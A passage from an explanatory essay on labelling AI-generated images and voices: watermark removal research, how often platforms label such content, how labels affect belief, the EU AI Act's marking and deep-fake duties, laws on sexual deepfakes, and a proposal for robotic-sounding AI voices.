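But people can deliberately remove hidden watermarks. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures, then used another model to remove the noise. This erased the great majority of the watermarks they tested, which did not include SynthID. Researchers at the University of Waterloo later reported that their tool UnMarker removed SynthID from most of the pictures they tested, although Google disputed the figure.

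A forger who passes a picture through a second model may remove its stylistic signature, hidden watermark and metadata in one step.

### Does anyone see the mark?

Platforms often don't label AI-generated pictures, though they could do so automatically by reading the hidden marks in every upload. In October 2025, the online publication Indicator posted about 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labeled only about 30% of them. The same month, The Washington Post uploaded one video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and the notice was hidden in the description.

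Suppose 95% of generated pictures keep their watermark, but only one viewer in 100 uploads them to a detector. The watermark would directly warn just under 1% of viewers. If the platform labelled 30% of the pictures, it could warn up to 30% of viewers, if they all noticed the label. By comparison, when people in Bünzli and Eppler's experiment were asked about a near-photographic generated picture, about seven in ten did not take it for a photograph.

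This calculation slightly understates the value of watermarks, because one person who checks a picture can tell many others. But a fact-check usually arrives after the picture has spread, and most pictures never get one.

### What labels do to belief

Visible labels reduce belief in true content as well as false content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "False". Many participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole story without human help.

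Those were written headlines, but *That's another doom I haven't thought about* found that labels similarly reduced belief in true claims with AI illustrations. The overall effect on accuracy depends on how much of the labelled material is false. Suppose 100 people read each of 100 labelled posts with AI illustrations, and ten of the posts make false claims. If the labels lower belief by nine percentage points for true and false claims alike, they prevent 90 false beliefs (10 × 100 × 0.09) and 810 true ones (90 × 100 × 0.09). If 90 of the posts made false claims, the numbers would be reversed.

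A stylistic signature has the same problem of marking pictures alike whether or not they are meant to deceive. A hidden watermark avoids this problem until a platform turns the watermark into a label. Labelling only some pictures also makes the rest look slightly more authentic, which is called the implied authenticity effect.

### Europe's two duties

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, and to make a way of detecting the mark available. People and organisations that use generators professionally must tell viewers when they publish a deep fake.

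The marking duty doesn't depend on how realistic a picture looks. A company that offered only cartoons, as Apple once did, would still have to mark them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the December date was a late compromise. The European Commission and the member states had wanted February 2027, and the European Parliament November 2026.

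A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Providers should generally use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark because no single technique is reliable enough, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). Detection should normally be free. The code also offers publishers a visible icon based on the letters "AI".

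The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. De Biase (2026) reported on 1 August, in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, that Meta had accepted it too.

Labels and watermarks still have two weaknesses in December 2026. First, people may have to try several companies' watermark detectors in turn, as CEPIC, a picture industry association, points out. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Second, the AI Act's marking duty doesn't oblige platforms to keep the marks, and the European Commission (2026) only encourages them to do so in its guidelines of 20 July. The code's rule against removing metadata, quoted by IPTC (2026), covers pictures that a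 signatory's own AI system transforms.

### When does a picture count as a deep fake?

Unlike the marking duty, the duty to tell viewers depends partly on how real the picture looks. Under the AI Act, a deep fake is AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles someone or something existing and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". According to the Commission's guidelines, a high degree of photorealism makes this more likely but "is not determinative".

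Under the guidelines, "existing" covers anything that could plausibly exist, so a photographic picture of an invented riot can be a deep fake. A photographic picture of a dragon normally isn't one, because it has no potential to mislead. This is close to the performance test for photorealism, which also depends on the subject. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

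Under the guidelines, for example, a cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event is not a deep fake. A newspaper would therefore need to label a photorealistic image of a protest, but usually not an obvious drawing of one. That gives professional users a reason to choose drawings, and a generator limited to drawn styles would suit them well. Failing to label a deep fake can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

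A stylistic signature on an otherwise photographic picture is less likely to remove the duty. Under the guidelines, publishers should consider children, older people and others in their expected audience who may know little about AI. Kim and colleagues found that older people are worse at recognising generated portraits, so a faint gloss that a 25-year-old recognises may not be enough. Publishers also cannot rely on a hidden watermark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools.

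In some ways the definition covers more than a limit on photorealism would. It would probably include a fake letter from a school, and it can include an advertisement that makes a sofa look better than it is. But a real sofa in a generated living room normally needs no label if the picture doesn't mislead customers about the sofa.

The duty also leaves out much of what people share. It applies to professional use, so someone who makes a picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket for fun doesn't have to label it. Publishers need to consider only the audience they can reasonably foresee, not everyone who might see a copy later. Deep fakes that are evidently satirical or artistic need only a discreet disclosure, such as a line in a film's credits. A visible style would remain in any of these pictures after a stranger reposted them.

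### Sexual images and the realism test

Two recent laws against sexual deepfakes also depend on realism. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers a generated image only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove reported images within 48 hours.

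The American test resembles the one researchers use to measure photorealism, but a court has to apply it to a single picture, which could be difficult. In Tan's experiment, people recognized about half of the pictures from the best generators as AI-generated, so two reasonable people could easily disagree about one picture. As viewers learn the signs of AI, a picture that once met the test might stop meeting it, even though it would be just as humiliating.

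The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers "realistic" images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without explicit consent. According to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an image is realistic if it depicts the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way. The setting can be absurd, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the Moon would be covered, but the ban excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions" of the body.

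Providers are liable if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The ban doesn't require companies to limit realism, but it gives them a reason to, because turning every uploaded person into an obvious cartoon would greatly reduce their legal risk.

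This makes sense if the harm is that viewers believe the picture, but less so for humiliation, which doesn't depend on belief. A degrading sexual cartoon of a colleague could fall outside both laws, even if everyone in the office recognised her. Before the European ban was adopted, critics quoted by Tech Policy Press were worried about gaps, including the requirement that a victim be identifiable.

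A recognisable house style creates a further difficulty under the American test. If a reasonable person could tell from the style that an otherwise lifelike nude was generated, the publisher could argue that the picture wasn't "indistinguishable" from a real one. A measure meant to protect viewers might then help the publisher who harmed the woman in the picture. Legislators could avoid this by asking whether people can recognise her instead of whether they would think the picture was real.

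Other laws may still help, as the European Commission notes that personality rights, data protection and criminal law continue to apply to labelled deep fakes. But evident artificiality can be a defence under some of them too. According to DLA Piper, it is an offence in France to share AI-generated content that shows an identifiable person without their consent, unless the artificial origin is evident or disclosed. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes.

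### Using several marks together

The measures fail in different ways, so a company could reasonably combine them. A default drawn style would warn casual viewers that an image is not a photograph. Users who asked for a photorealistic image could get one with a hidden watermark and signed metadata, and the platform could add a visible label when it detected either. Cameras could sign real photographs, which would help honest photographers.

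Combining metadata with a watermark helps less than it would if the two failed independently, because someone trying to deceive will attack both together. If the failures were independent, and metadata survived 20% of the time and a watermark 90%, at least one would survive 92% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.1). The combination also does nothing about a generator that adds neither.

For a company that won't give up photorealism, an automatic label based on a watermark is probably the best available substitute for a visible style. It lets the furniture shop keep its realistic living room. But it depends on platforms to read the watermark, and Apple didn't include a watermark reader even in its own Photos app. A company that wants its pictures to carry a warning wherever they appear still has to change how they look.

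### Should AI voices sound robotic?

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan made a similar proposal for speech in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025). They suggested that companies put all AI voices through a ring modulator, an effect that film and television makers used to make actors sound like robots. It multiplies the voice by a steady tone:

y(t) = x(t) · [(1 − a) + a · sin(2πft)]

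This is one simple way to write the effect, where x(t) is the original voice, y(t) is the result, f is the frequency of the tone and a is the strength of the effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggested a frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a minimum strength of about 20%. With a 50-hertz tone, the effect adds faint sounds at 150 and 250 hertz to a part of the voice at 200 hertz, making it sound metallic. The words remain easy to understand, and a computer can apply the effect during a live call.

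This is a stylistic signature for sound, and it is more promising in two respects than one for pictures. People already know from decades of films what a robot sounds like, but a company would have to teach them what a particular gloss or colour means. Listeners also have little chance to use a detector during a phone call. Someone who hears what sounds like a grandson asking for bail money needs to know immediately whether the voice is real.

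Schneier and Raghavan accepted that scammers wouldn't comply, but they expected most AI speech to come from big companies' popular services, where a common standard could still help. The same argument supports a visible style on popular image generators, though scammers wouldn't comply there either. Their voice proposal would also disadvantage people who have good reasons to want a natural synthetic voice, such as those who have lost their own to illness.
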